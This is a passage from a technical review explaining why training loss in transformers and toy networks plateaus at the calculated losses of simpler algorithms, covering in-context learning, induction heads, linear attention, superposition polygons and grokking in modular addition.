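Park and colleagues had to fit new weights for every network and every point in training. Wurgaft and colleagues found a formula for the weights, using only the memorising and generalising predictors. They tested it on three tasks, each with a fixed list of between 4 and 4,096 items:

- "Balls and urns" is the earlier dice task, with urns of coloured balls in place of dice.
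- The regression task is the one that Raventós and colleagues used.
- In the classification task, the list consists of items with binary labels. The network sees a sequence of labelled items and then a noisy copy of one of them, whose label it must give. It can copy the label from the sequence or recall it from training.

To see which predictor a network resembled, they defined a relative distance. If d(h, G) is the distance between the network's predictions and the generalising predictor's, and d(h, M) is the distance to the memorising predictor's, then

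relative distance = ½ · [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

The relative distance is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. It does not measure how close the network is to either, because a network equally far from both has a relative distance of 0.5 whether it blends the two or does something unrelated. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the absolute distances.

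Their formula for the weight on the memorising predictor after N training steps is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the difference between the two predictors' calculated losses on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure how complex the predictors are. The researchers estimated them by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor and taking the size of the smallest file. For the memorising predictor, that data includes the whole list. The formula describes a trade-off between loss and complexity, much like the one Carroll and colleagues proposed for regression.

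Of the three fitted parameters, α controls how quickly the benefit of further training diminishes, β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the overall rate at which evidence accumulates. If α were 0.5, for example, four times as many training steps would double the first term. For each setting, the researchers fitted one set of values to some of the networks from 11 training runs, then predicted the outputs of the rest. Applying Park and colleagues' method to the same data would often require more than 900 separately fitted values.

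Across 72 combinations of task and network settings, the average quality of fit was

- an R² of 0.97 for regression, meaning that the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions
- an agreement of 0.92 for classification
- a rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns.

The last figure is a weaker test than the first because a rank correlation shows only that the predictions are in the right order. Better evidence comes from the relative distance, which the researchers did not use in the fitting. Its correlation with the formula's weight was 0.98 or 0.99 on all three tasks.

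The formula does not apply at the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude this period by requiring that the best blend of the two predictors come close to the network's outputs, so their statement that the formula works throughout training is true only after that point.

Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues, who found that with long enough lists, more training brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. In the balls and urns task, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards the memorising predictor even with long lists. According to their formula, the time until a network switches grows faster than the list does, and could be infinite if the two predictors' losses become almost equal. Gibson and colleagues also expect networks with very long lists never to switch, but because the networks have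 limited capacity to store chains. Experiments can't easily separate these accounts, because all of them predict little visible change in a training run of practical length. Wurgaft and colleagues needed 10 million steps to study the switch with 512 urns.

### A loss between two lines

If a network's predictions blend those of two candidate algorithms, its loss can settle between their calculated losses without the network following a third algorithm. However, the loss's position between them does not directly give the weights of the blend.

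Suppose loss is measured by squared error, and a network's predictions give weight λ to the memorising predictor and 1 − λ to ridge regression. On training tasks, where the memorising predictor is optimal, the network's excess loss is (1 − λ)² times that of ridge regression. On new tasks, where ridge regression is optimal, it is λ² times that of the memorising predictor. An equal blend therefore has a loss a quarter of the way from the better predictor's loss to the worse one's on both kinds of task.

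If a network blends the two predictors, a loss halfway between the lines on training tasks would mean that λ is 0.29. But a network could also reach the halfway point by using the memorising predictor on a random half of the sequences and ridge regression on the rest. On new tasks, the blend's loss would be about 9% of the way from the ridge line to the memorising line, while the switching network's would again be halfway. The losses alone are enough to check for a fixed blend. Take the fraction of the way from the memorising line to the ridge line on training tasks, and from the ridge line to the memorising line on new tasks. For any fixed blend, the square roots of these two fractions add up to 1.

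Cross-entropy has no equally simple formula for a blend's loss, but the loss is never higher than the weighted average of the two rules' losses. The weights can also vary within a sequence. In some of the networks that Park and colleagues trained, the balance between the rules changed with context length, so a loss averaged over all positions combines many different blends.

### Plateaus in a classification task

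A plateau can also correspond to a strategy that uses only part of the available information. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention network on a task with 64 classes of items, 32 labels, and three assignments of labels to classes. The network saw four items labelled under one assignment and had to label a fifth. The program did not deliberately include the fifth item's class among the four, so the network could not rely on copying the answer and had to work out which assignment was in use.

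The researchers compared accuracies instead of losses. Accuracy rose in three stages, with plateaus at 30–40% and about 75% before it reached 100%. In the first stage, the network attended only to the item it had to label. Someone who knew all three assignments but ignored the examples would have to guess among three labels and would be right about a third of the time. If the assignments are independent and random, two of the three labels sometimes coincide, which raises the best possible accuracy without the examples to 36%, in the middle of the observed 30–40% range.

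During the second plateau, the network also attended to the labels of the examples, but did not connect them with their items. Minegishi and colleagues calculated the accuracy of this strategy for a simpler version of the task, with two assignments, as many labels as classes (K of each) and no repeated classes in a sequence. Each assignment offers one possible answer. If one of those two labels appears among the examples, it already belongs to another item, so the other label must be correct. This happens with probability

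1 − C(K − 2, 4)/C(K − 1, 4) = 4/(K − 1)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. In all other cases the network has to guess between two labels, so its expected accuracy is ½ + 2/(K − 1). That is 79% for 8 classes and 63% for 16.

The networks' accuracy closely followed the calculated values as the number of classes changed, which is better evidence than a match at a single value. But the researchers masked the attention during training to isolate this strategy. The match shows that the strategy produces the calculated accuracy, but it doesn't establish that a network trained without the mask would learn it.

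For the original task, the paper gives no calculated accuracy for comparison, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that each class receives its label independently and at random. Some labels are then more common under one assignment than under another, so the four labels alone are evidence about which assignment is in use. Choosing the assignment that makes them most probable would be correct about 78% of the time. The network's 75% accuracy on its second plateau was therefore probably close to the best that the labels alone allow.

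Accuracy is a weaker basis for comparison than loss, because it depends only on which label the network gives the highest probability. On the first plateau, a network that gives each of three possible labels a probability of one third has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A network that puts almost all its probability on one of those labels has about the same accuracy but a far higher loss.

The attention patterns changed at the same times as the accuracy, which is separate evidence for the stages. In networks with several attention heads, the accuracy rose more smoothly and the plateaus were harder to see. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, and different heads sometimes implemented different strategies at the same time.

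## Why does training pause at the loss of a simpler algorithm?

Training slows down wherever small changes to the weights barely change the loss. For several small models, researchers have proved that this happens at weights that implement a simpler algorithm. These proofs give a reason why a loss curve would flatten at a candidate algorithm's loss rather than at some other value.

### Stationary points and saddles

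Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. At a stationary point, all the slopes are zero, so weights that started exactly there would never change. Some stationary points are minima, where the loss rises in every direction. Others are saddles, where it rises in some directions and falls in others.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how a saddle produces a plateau. Suppose its loss is (1 − ab)²/2, which is zero when ab = 1. The slope of the loss is −b(1 − ab) with respect to a and −a(1 − ab) with respect to b. Both slopes are zero at a = b = 0, because changing one weight has no effect on the loss while the other is zero.

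If both weights start at 0.01, their product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9, where time is the number of steps multiplied by a small step size. If they start at 0.0001, the first stage takes 8.1 units and the second still takes 2.2. The loss curve therefore has a long flat stretch and then a rapid drop, even though the training procedure doesn't change.

Larger networks behave similarly near a saddle. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer trained on a single fixed Markov chain with one especially common symbol. They proved that there is a stationary point where the network predicts the chain's long-run symbol frequencies whatever the context, so its loss equals the entropy of those frequencies. This point is typically a saddle that training can leave only by changing the attention weights. In their experiments,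 training approached this point before the attention weights began to grow.

### Why errors can cancel

The networks that Edelman and colleagues trained saw a new chain in every sequence, so they could not store one set of frequencies. Varre and colleagues found a condition that covers this case. It starts from the slope of the loss. Let t(s) be the true probability that the next symbol is s, and m(s) the network's probability. The slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to a weight θ is the average of −Σ t(s) · ∂ln m(s)/∂θ. Since the network's probabilities always add up to 1, Σ m(s) · ∂ln m(s)/∂θ is zero, and adding it gives

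slope = average over contexts of Σ [m(s) − t(s)] · ∂ln m(s)/∂θ

The first factor is the network's prediction error. The second is its sensitivity, which is how much the log probability of s changes when the weight changes.

If the sensitivity depends only on the chain and the last few symbols, older symbols affect the slope only through the true probability t(s). Averaging over them replaces t(s) with the probability of s given only the last few symbols. If the network predicts that probability, the average error is zero. When this holds for every weight, the network is at a stationary point, although it could predict better by using more of the context.

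In the earlier two-state chain, which switches from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.5, the unigram rule gives B a probability of 1/6 after either symbol once the context is long. This is too high by 1/15 after an A and too low by 1/3 after a B. The chain is in A five times as often as in B, so the errors cancel on average. The loss therefore has zero slope with respect to a weight whose effect is the same after both symbols, even though every prediction is wrong.

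The earlier mixture of the bigram rule and a uniform guess has the same loss but no such cancellation. If a network could adjust the proportions of the mixture, doing so would lower its loss, and there would be no reason for training to pause there.

### Building the simpler rules into a transformer

The condition applies to the network's weights as well as its predictions, so Varre and colleagues had to show that weights satisfying it exist. They used a simplified two-layer transformer. For a task in which each symbol depends on the n − 1 before it, each head in the first layer copies the symbol from a fixed number of places back. The second layer attends to earlier positions with the same recent history, which gives the n-gram rule (the bigram rule is the case n = 2).

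Switching off the heads that look furthest back gives the k-gram rule for any smaller k. Using an older symbol requires two sets of weights, one to fetch it and another to compare it with earlier history. Both sets are zero when the head is off, so changing only one has no effect, similar to a and b in the two-weight model.

These weights are stationary only in a limit. The network's counts equal the true probabilities only if the sequence is infinitely long, and its attention ignores non-matching positions completely only if the attention weights are infinitely large. If T is the sequence length and c the scale of the attention weights, the size of the gradient is at most of the order of

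√c · (mean squared error of the counts) + T√c · e^(−c)

The paper states that the first error falls exponentially with T, which appears too optimistic. For a coin with probability p, the mean squared error of an observed frequency is p(1 − p)/T, so it falls only in proportion to 1/T. The gradient still vanishes if c grows in proportion to T, as the paper assumes, but only about as fast as 1/√T. The paper's term "near-stationary" is therefore fairly loose for short sequences.

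In a task where each symbol depended on the three before it, the test loss had plateaus that overlapped with the calculated losses of the 1-gram, 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram rules. A second experiment used five symbols, sequences of length 32 and two heads in the first layer, with each symbol depending on the two before it. Both heads first attended evenly to all earlier symbols. On the plateau where the network behaved like the 2-gram rule, both attended to the previous symbol. The theory allows the second head either to duplicate the first, as it did here, or to switch off. One head later shifted its attention to the symbol two places back.

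The theory explains why training is slow near these rules, but not why it approaches them or in what order. For example, under some further assumptions, a rule that matches only the symbol two places back is also stationary, but training in this experiment went through the ordinary bigram rule.

The condition also helps explain why Edelman and colleagues' minimal model spent little or no time at the unigram loss. That model has a separate weight for every pair of current and earlier symbols. Its sensitivity therefore depends on the current symbol even when its predictions do not, and the errors in the example above no longer cancel. They calculated the first training step from uniform weights, using two symbols and a simplified loss function. This step raised the weights for matching symbols about four times as much as the others. The position weights began to single out the previous symbol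 only on the second step.

### How a network leaves the unigram plateau

Gibson and colleagues worked out what happens next for a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of chains. They used the fact that the symbols are interchangeable to reduce the network to eight weights and a set of position weights. Like the full transformer, this model stayed near the unigram loss for a long time and then dropped sharply to the bigram loss. Two quantities accounted for most of the change:

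- δ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol.
- β is how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the first layer's output matches the current symbol.

An induction head needs both β and δ to be large. A rough calculation suggests that neither helps without the other, so β = δ = 0 is a saddle point and the loss falls as the product βδ grows. But the product is also positive when both are negative, which does not produce an induction head, so the calculation can't explain why networks reliably learn positive values.

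In a more careful calculation, each quantity has a small benefit of its own. δ helps because random chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the same symbol after two steps. With ten symbols and uniformly drawn rows, the average probability is 10.8% instead of 10%. The previous symbol is therefore a weak clue to the next one, and attending to it helps a little. This clue first acts through a part of the network that the finished induction head does not use.

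For β, suppose that B usually follows A, and the current symbol is A. At this stage, the first layer averages all the symbols up to each position. At earlier occurrences of B, this average contains slightly more A than usual, because an A has probably just occurred. The second layer can therefore use the amount of A in the averages to find these positions slightly more often than chance, and the B's there are good predictions of the next symbol.

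Near the plateau, the two quantities grow at the approximate rates

dβ/dt = I · H/(3N) and dδ/dt = F/(3N)

where N is the sequence length, H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is roughly ln N, and I and F are positive constants that depend on how the program draws the chains. Both rates go to zero as N grows, which agrees with Varre and colleagues' result that the unigram rule is stationary only for infinitely long sequences. For finite sequences, the plateau has a slight slope, and the network moves down it steadily without needing a lucky fluctuation. Once β and δ are around 1, the softmax in the attention layers greatly amplifies further changes, and the loss drops sharply.

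The rates imply that the plateau's length is proportional to N/ln N if the training loss includes only the prediction after the last symbol. If the loss includes every position, the length is proportional to about 2N/(ln N)². Increasing the number of symbols from 256 to 1,024 should make the plateau 3.2 times as long in the first case and 2.6 times as long in the second. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the first formula in their reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first feedforward block. The theory does not fully describe training with more sophisticated optimisers or other ways of encoding positions.

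The researchers also tested the cause by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence after generating it. This removes the direct benefit of δ but keeps the longer-range patterns that drive β. The theory predicts that β should still grow in proportion to time t, but that δ should grow as t² instead of t, because it can now grow only with the help of β. Both predictions were correct. This is stronger evidence than a match between a plateau and a horizontal line, because the researchers removed one proposed cause and predicted how the growth would change.

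### Training data without a useful unigram rule

Edelman and colleagues asked whether the unigram rule helps a network learn the bigram rule or only delays it. They trained transformers on a range of chain distributions, from ones where the unigram rule was optimal to ones where it was no better than a uniform guess. Networks trained on chains with little unigram signal learned faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original distribution. The researchers concluded that the simpler rule probably delays learning of the better one.

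Another explanation is that the altered data make the bigram rule easier to learn. With two symbols, the unigram rule is useless when the two switching probabilities are equal, because every chain then spends half its time in each state. If this shared probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the bigram rule has a loss of 0.5 nats, which is 0.193 below the loss of a uniform guess. On the original data, a network on the unigram plateau could lower its loss by only 0.083 nats by learning the bigram rule. According to Gibson and colleagues' formulas, the altered chains would also double F and at least double I, so β and δ would grow at least twice as fast. The plateau could therefore be shorter even if the unigram rule were not a distraction. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would need data that remove the unigram signal without strengthening the bigram signal.

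### Several plateaus in linear attention

In regression, the number of plateaus can depend on how a network's weights are arranged, even when the task and the final solution are the same. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, compared two versions of a linear attention layer on noise-free data. Both first average the products of answers and inputs, giving a vector s = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. For a new input x, each head then contributes

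- v · sᵀUx in the merged version, where v is a number and U a matrix
- v · (k · s) · (q · x) in the separate version, where k and q are vectors, called the key and the query.

The version with separate key and query matrices is closer to real transformers, but theoretical work often merges them into one matrix. When training starts from small weights, the merged version's loss plateaus at the loss of always predicting zero, then drops abruptly once. With D input variables, the separate version's loss drops D times, with plateaus between the drops. Both versions end up learning the same preconditioned gradient step that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett identified in 2023.

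On its plateaus, the separate version approximates principal component regression, which uses only the few directions in which the inputs vary most. The network adds one direction at each drop in loss, in decreasing order of variance.

We can calculate the heights of the plateaus by treating each direction separately. Let λ be the variance of the inputs in one direction and V the sum of the variances in all directions. If the network has not learned this direction, it contributes λ to the squared error. If it has, the network multiplies the corresponding component of s by some factor a, and the contribution is

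λ · (1 − 2aλ + a² · [λ² + λ(λ + V)/N])

The term in square brackets is the mean square of that component of s, including the error from having only N examples. With the best value of a, the contribution falls to

λ · (1 − N/(N + 1 + V/λ))

When every variance is 1, this gives the normalised error of one gradient step from the earlier calculation, (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, N was 31 and the variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives these losses:

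| Directions learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss in a long context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.641 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.377 | 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.136 | 0 |

The plateaus in six training runs matched the calculated values well. Later plateaus lasted longer because the time needed to learn a direction with variance λ is proportional to 1/λ². From the same starting weights, a direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long to learn as one with variance 0.4.

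Each of the 16 subsets of the four directions gives a stationary point, but training from small weights visits only the five in the table. Some of the others have losses similar or identical to those of the five. In a long context, a network that had learned the directions with variances 0.3 and 0.1 would have a loss of 0.6, the same as one that had learned only the direction with variance 0.4. Zhang and colleagues could rule this out because the key vectors lined up with the expected directions one at a time.

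A network can also pass through these rules without pausing at each one. Another experiment used eight directions and varied the number of key and query pairs in each head. With one pair per head, the loss had eight plateaus. With two pairs it had four clear ones, and with four pairs only two. All the pairs in a head share one value weight v, so once v has grown for the first pair, the others learn quickly. Larger starting weights also shortened the plateaus, and with the largest ones the loss fell smoothly. A missing plateau is therefore not evidence that a network skipped an algorithm. The contrast between one drop and several remained when softmax was added.

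Another exactly solved model helps show where the plateaus come from. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) studied a model whose answers are vectors. They assumed that its weight matrices and the tasks share the same principal directions as the inputs. Each direction then has its own pair of weights, which are multiplied together and grow on a timescale proportional to 1/λ². The loss again alternates between plateaus and drops, although each product has only two factors, as in the merged version.

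*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) leaves only one matrix to train. The prediction is then linear in the weights and the loss is quadratic, so there are no saddles. Each component of the weights approaches its final value exponentially from the start. Progress may be slow in some directions, but training can't stall with two weights each too small for the other to grow quickly.

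### Polygons in a model of superposition

A candidate can be a geometric arrangement of a network's weights rather than a prediction rule for sequences. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates losses for such arrangements. Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions. The paper's network compresses an input with several features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the input from them. Only one feature is active at a time, with a size drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

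The weights for each feature form an arrow in a plane. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that certain regular polygons, with the arrows pointing to the corners, are stationary points. With six features, the calculated loss is

- 0.06874 for a pentagon that ignores the sixth feature
- 0.06180 for a pentagon that always outputs the same positive constant for the sixth feature
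- 0.04819 for a hexagon.

The sixth feature is active a sixth of the time and averages ½ when active, so its overall average is 1/12. Always guessing this average instead of zero lowers the squared error by (1/12)², or 0.0069, which is the difference between the two pentagons' losses.

During training, the loss alternated between plateaus and sudden drops as the arrangement of the arrows changed, and Chen and colleagues report that the polygons they had identified also governed this process. Here the researchers can see the proposed solution directly in the weights, so they do not have to infer it from the loss.

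They also noticed that each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that Carroll and colleagues later used for regression. They suggest that a corresponding change in the Bayesian posterior underlies each drop, but this remains a hypothesis about ordinary training. For example, by the theory's two main terms, the second pentagon is always worse than the hexagon, because it has the same coefficient (8.5) and a higher loss. But it is a stationary point, so gradient descent could still slow down there.

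### Does every plateau correspond to an algorithm?

Some plateaus look more like a failure to compute anything useful than like a simpler algorithm. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on several algorithmic tasks. In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, then must output the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17).

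The network soon learned to copy the first number, but its other outputs were mostly wrong and repetitive. Within about 50 training steps, around 80% of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). Both effects faded as the network learned the task.

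However, a network with repetitive outputs may still be using a simple prediction rule. Gopalani and Hu generated the outputs by always taking the most probable symbol. Suppose that, after the first output, a network ignores the inputs and predicts from the overall frequencies of the sums. Zero comes up in 1/16 of cases and every other value in 15/256, so the network's prediction would be almost uniform, but taking the most probable symbol would give zero every time. Representing the positions differently would do little to improve such a network's predictions.

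The loss from copying the first number and guessing the rest from their frequencies can be calculated. The entropy of the sums is 2.833 nats, and the training loss also includes the input numbers, at ln 16 = 2.773 nats each. Averaged over the 32 predictions in a sequence, the loss would be 2.63 nats on the plateau and 1.30 nats once the network had solved the task. A plateau at 2.63 would support the idea that the network follows this rule, while a clearly higher one would mean that the repetition was a real distortion of its probabilities.

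Other tasks are harder to explain this way. When the network had to rearrange a sequence in a given order, it produced the right symbols in the wrong order during the plateau. That description does not specify a probability for each symbol, so calculating its loss requires further assumptions. The mathematical results show that certain simple rules are stationary or nearly so, but not that every stationary point carries out a recognisable rule, so they do not guarantee that every plateau has a precise rule behind it. Even for the superposition model, Chen and colleagues call their classification partial.

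A network can also change internally while its loss stays steady. In the summing task, the share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually while the loss was still nearly flat. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by ten from the start of training, the network learned faster and its representations were much less similar, with a peak cosine similarity of about 0.6. Reducing the attention on those positions prolonged the plateau. Starting with a fully trained network's attention weights eliminated any significant plateau, but starting with its feedforward block or embeddings did not. Even if the network's outputs on this plateau follow a simple rule, the plateau lasts because the network is slow to learn where to attend.

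## How is the method used to study grokking?

Most research on grokking uses tasks in which every question has exactly one right answer. The lowest possible loss on these tasks is zero, and every correct algorithm can get arbitrarily close to it, so a network's final loss is poor evidence of which algorithm it has learned. Researchers have had to find other informative losses or rely on other kinds of evidence.

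Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network reads two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

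In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. The model soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

### Why the final loss is uninformative

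The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. If the right answer's score is higher than all the others by s, and the others are equal, the loss is

ln(1 + 112e^(−s))

A lookup table that scores the right answer s higher than every other answer would have a loss of 0.56 nats for s = 5, 0.0051 for s = 10 and 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ for s = 20. Any algorithm that always ranks the right answer first can lower its loss by multiplying its scores by a larger number. The final loss of Nanda and colleagues' network was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, almost the same as the lookup table's loss for s = 20.

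How far the scores grow depends on the training procedure, particularly weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. In a simplified example where training minimises the loss plus a penalty of λs²/2, the loss settles at 0.0094 nats when λ = 0.001 and at 0.0011 nats when λ = 0.0001. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from the change in λ.

The excess-loss identity still holds here, but it proves less than on a noisy task. A loss near zero guarantees that the network gives almost all its probability to the right answer, and every correct algorithm does that. A network that has only memorised the training pairs also does it on those pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with addition modulo 7, where a memorising predictor and one that has learned the rule both have zero loss on three training examples.

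Higher losses can be more informative. A uniform guess among 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or 4.73 nats. If p is not prime, some partial solutions also have losses that can be calculated. With p = 10, a network that computed only whether the answer was odd or even would have a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. One that computed only the answer's remainder after division by 5 would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

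A network that has memorised its training pairs has no such fixed loss on unseen pairs, because its average loss there depends on how confident its mistakes are. If it gives a wrong answer a logit lead of 20 over the correct one, its loss on that pair is about 20 nats, far worse than chance.

### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out their network's algorithm from its weights and activations. It treats numbers as angles on a circle, where adding 113 leads back to the starting point. For a frequency k, the angle for the number a is w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

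1. The embedding, the network's first set of weights, converts a and b into the sines and cosines of w_k·a and w_k·b.
2. The attention layer and feedforward block combine these into the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b), using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w_k(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies.

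Each cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but the best wrong answer would score only 0.0015 less. The network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, because an answer that is nearly right at one frequency is usually far off at another.

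To test this description, the researchers fitted one coefficient per frequency and replaced the network's scores with the resulting formula. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and its loss was 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the network's. The agreement between the scores is much better evidence about whether the network matches the candidate algorithm than the ratio of the losses is. When the loss is this small, increasing the correct answer's lead of about 20 by just ln 5, or 1.6, divides the loss by five, even though that difference would look like a clear mismatch on a logarithmic plot.

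### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on these frequencies at each point in training. They used a Fourier transform to write its scores as a sum of waves in a and b, deleted some of the waves, and recalculated the loss. For the restricted loss, they kept only the waves that the algorithm uses, plus a constant. For the excluded loss, they removed only the five key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs.

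These losses divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the second phase, the ordinary training loss stayed flat but the excluded loss rose, which means the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies to answer the training pairs correctly. The trigonometric circuit was therefore forming thousands of epochs before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. The researchers attribute the late improvement to weight decay, which removed the memorised answers once the circuit could replace them.

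Restricted and excluded losses are calculated from the network's own outputs, so unlike an analytic loss, they cannot be calculated before training and do not provide a fixed value to compare with the loss curve. Researchers also need to know the key frequencies, which here came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as typical of such progress measures, which researchers derive from a completed mechanism and then apply to earlier stages of training. However, these losses can test whether the network's performance depends on particular components, which a matching loss cannot do.

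A calculated loss is still useful as a reference point. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the network's activations that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27 nats. The calculated loss of a uniform guess is lower, at 4.73 nats, so the remaining activity did not help the network find the answer.

Deleting part of a network's computation could harm it whether or not the hypothesis is right, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted each of the 56 frequencies in turn. Only the five key ones mattered, and deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control with random frequencies. For networks trained with p = 31, it keeps or removes the k strongest frequencies in the input, then does the same with k frequencies drawn at random, averaging over 20 draws. It ranks the frequencies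 using only the first-layer weights.

Another measure is defined by the task alone, so it doesn't require choosing frequencies from the finished network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, calculate the share of the variation in a network's hidden activations that depends only on a + b. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer and p = 31, and chose steps 4,500 to 12,000 in advance for analysis. In every run, the training loss varied by less than 8% over these steps, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

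They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did, so the useful features were present before the network's own output layer could use them. The training method took steps of fixed length even when the gradient was small, which probably helped the features keep changing while the loss stayed flat.

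### Weights written down in advance

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked in the opposite direction, writing down weights that solve the task and then checking whether training finds similar ones. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. For the numbers n and m, hidden unit k computes

[cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)]²

where φ₁ and φ₂ are random phases, different for each unit. One of the terms in the expanded square is cos(2πk(n + m)/p + φ₁ + φ₂). The weight from this unit to answer q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, multiplying the two gives a term ½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p), in which the random phases have cancelled. Added up over N hidden units, this term gives N/2 for the right answer and about zero for every other. All the remaining terms still contain random phases and mostly cancel one another.

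The solution becomes exact only as the width N goes to infinity, but we can use Gromov's formulas to estimate its loss at each finite width. The leftover terms add up to about √N. If the outputs are rescaled to minimize the squared error, that error is about v/(1 + v) times the error of always outputting zero, where v = 4p/N. With p = 97, this ratio is 0.44 for 500 hidden units and 0.07 for 5,000.

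However, Gromov compared the written-down solution with trained networks in three other ways:

- In the trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was strongly concentrated around zero, especially with the more sophisticated of two training methods.
- The inputs to each output unit had the predicted pattern of frequencies. The written-down weights also produced some weak extra peaks.
- Accuracy rose with width for both, but the trained networks were more accurate at a given width, because training had found phases that cancelled better than random ones.

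The last result suggests that comparing losses would have been misleading. The trained networks would probably have had a lower loss than the written-down weights, which would have counted against a hypothesis that the phases strongly support.

Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay or any other penalty, while Nanda and colleagues' did not. Gromov used a different loss function, squared error, which penalises scores for being too large as well as too small. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the written-down solution to sums of more than two numbers, and again compares it with trained networks by measuring how periodic the weights are.

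### Frequencies learned one at a time

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the best example of calculated plateaus in modular addition. Its theory describes two-layer networks that start training with very small weights. At first, all the hidden units are dormant, meaning they have almost no effect on the output. Each unit slowly turns towards the direction in which it could best reduce the remaining error, while the loss stays flat. When one unit becomes large enough to affect the output, the loss drops as the active units quickly adjust to minimise it. The units that are still dormant then begin turning towards directions that reduce the error that is left.

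To apply this to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent the number a by a fixed list of p values, x, rotated by a places. The network sees the rotated lists for a and b and must output the list rotated by a + b. Let |x̂[k]| be the strength of frequency k in the list. The theory predicts that the network learns the frequencies from strongest to weakest. Its loss, half the squared error, plateaus at

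loss = sum of |x̂[k]|²/p over the frequencies not yet learned

One experiment used p = 20 and a list made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The formula gives the losses below. The theory also gives a lower bound on the time from the start of training to each drop in loss, and this bound is proportional to 1/|x̂[k]|³.

| Frequencies learned | Predicted loss | Earliest time of the next drop (relative) |
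|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 64 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | – |

Kunin and colleagues plot the observed power of the network's output at each frequency, not the height of each loss plateau. The network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and its curves closely followed those from a numerical simulation of the theory that started from the same weights. This supports the predicted losses indirectly, because the loss on each plateau is the power that the network has not yet learned.

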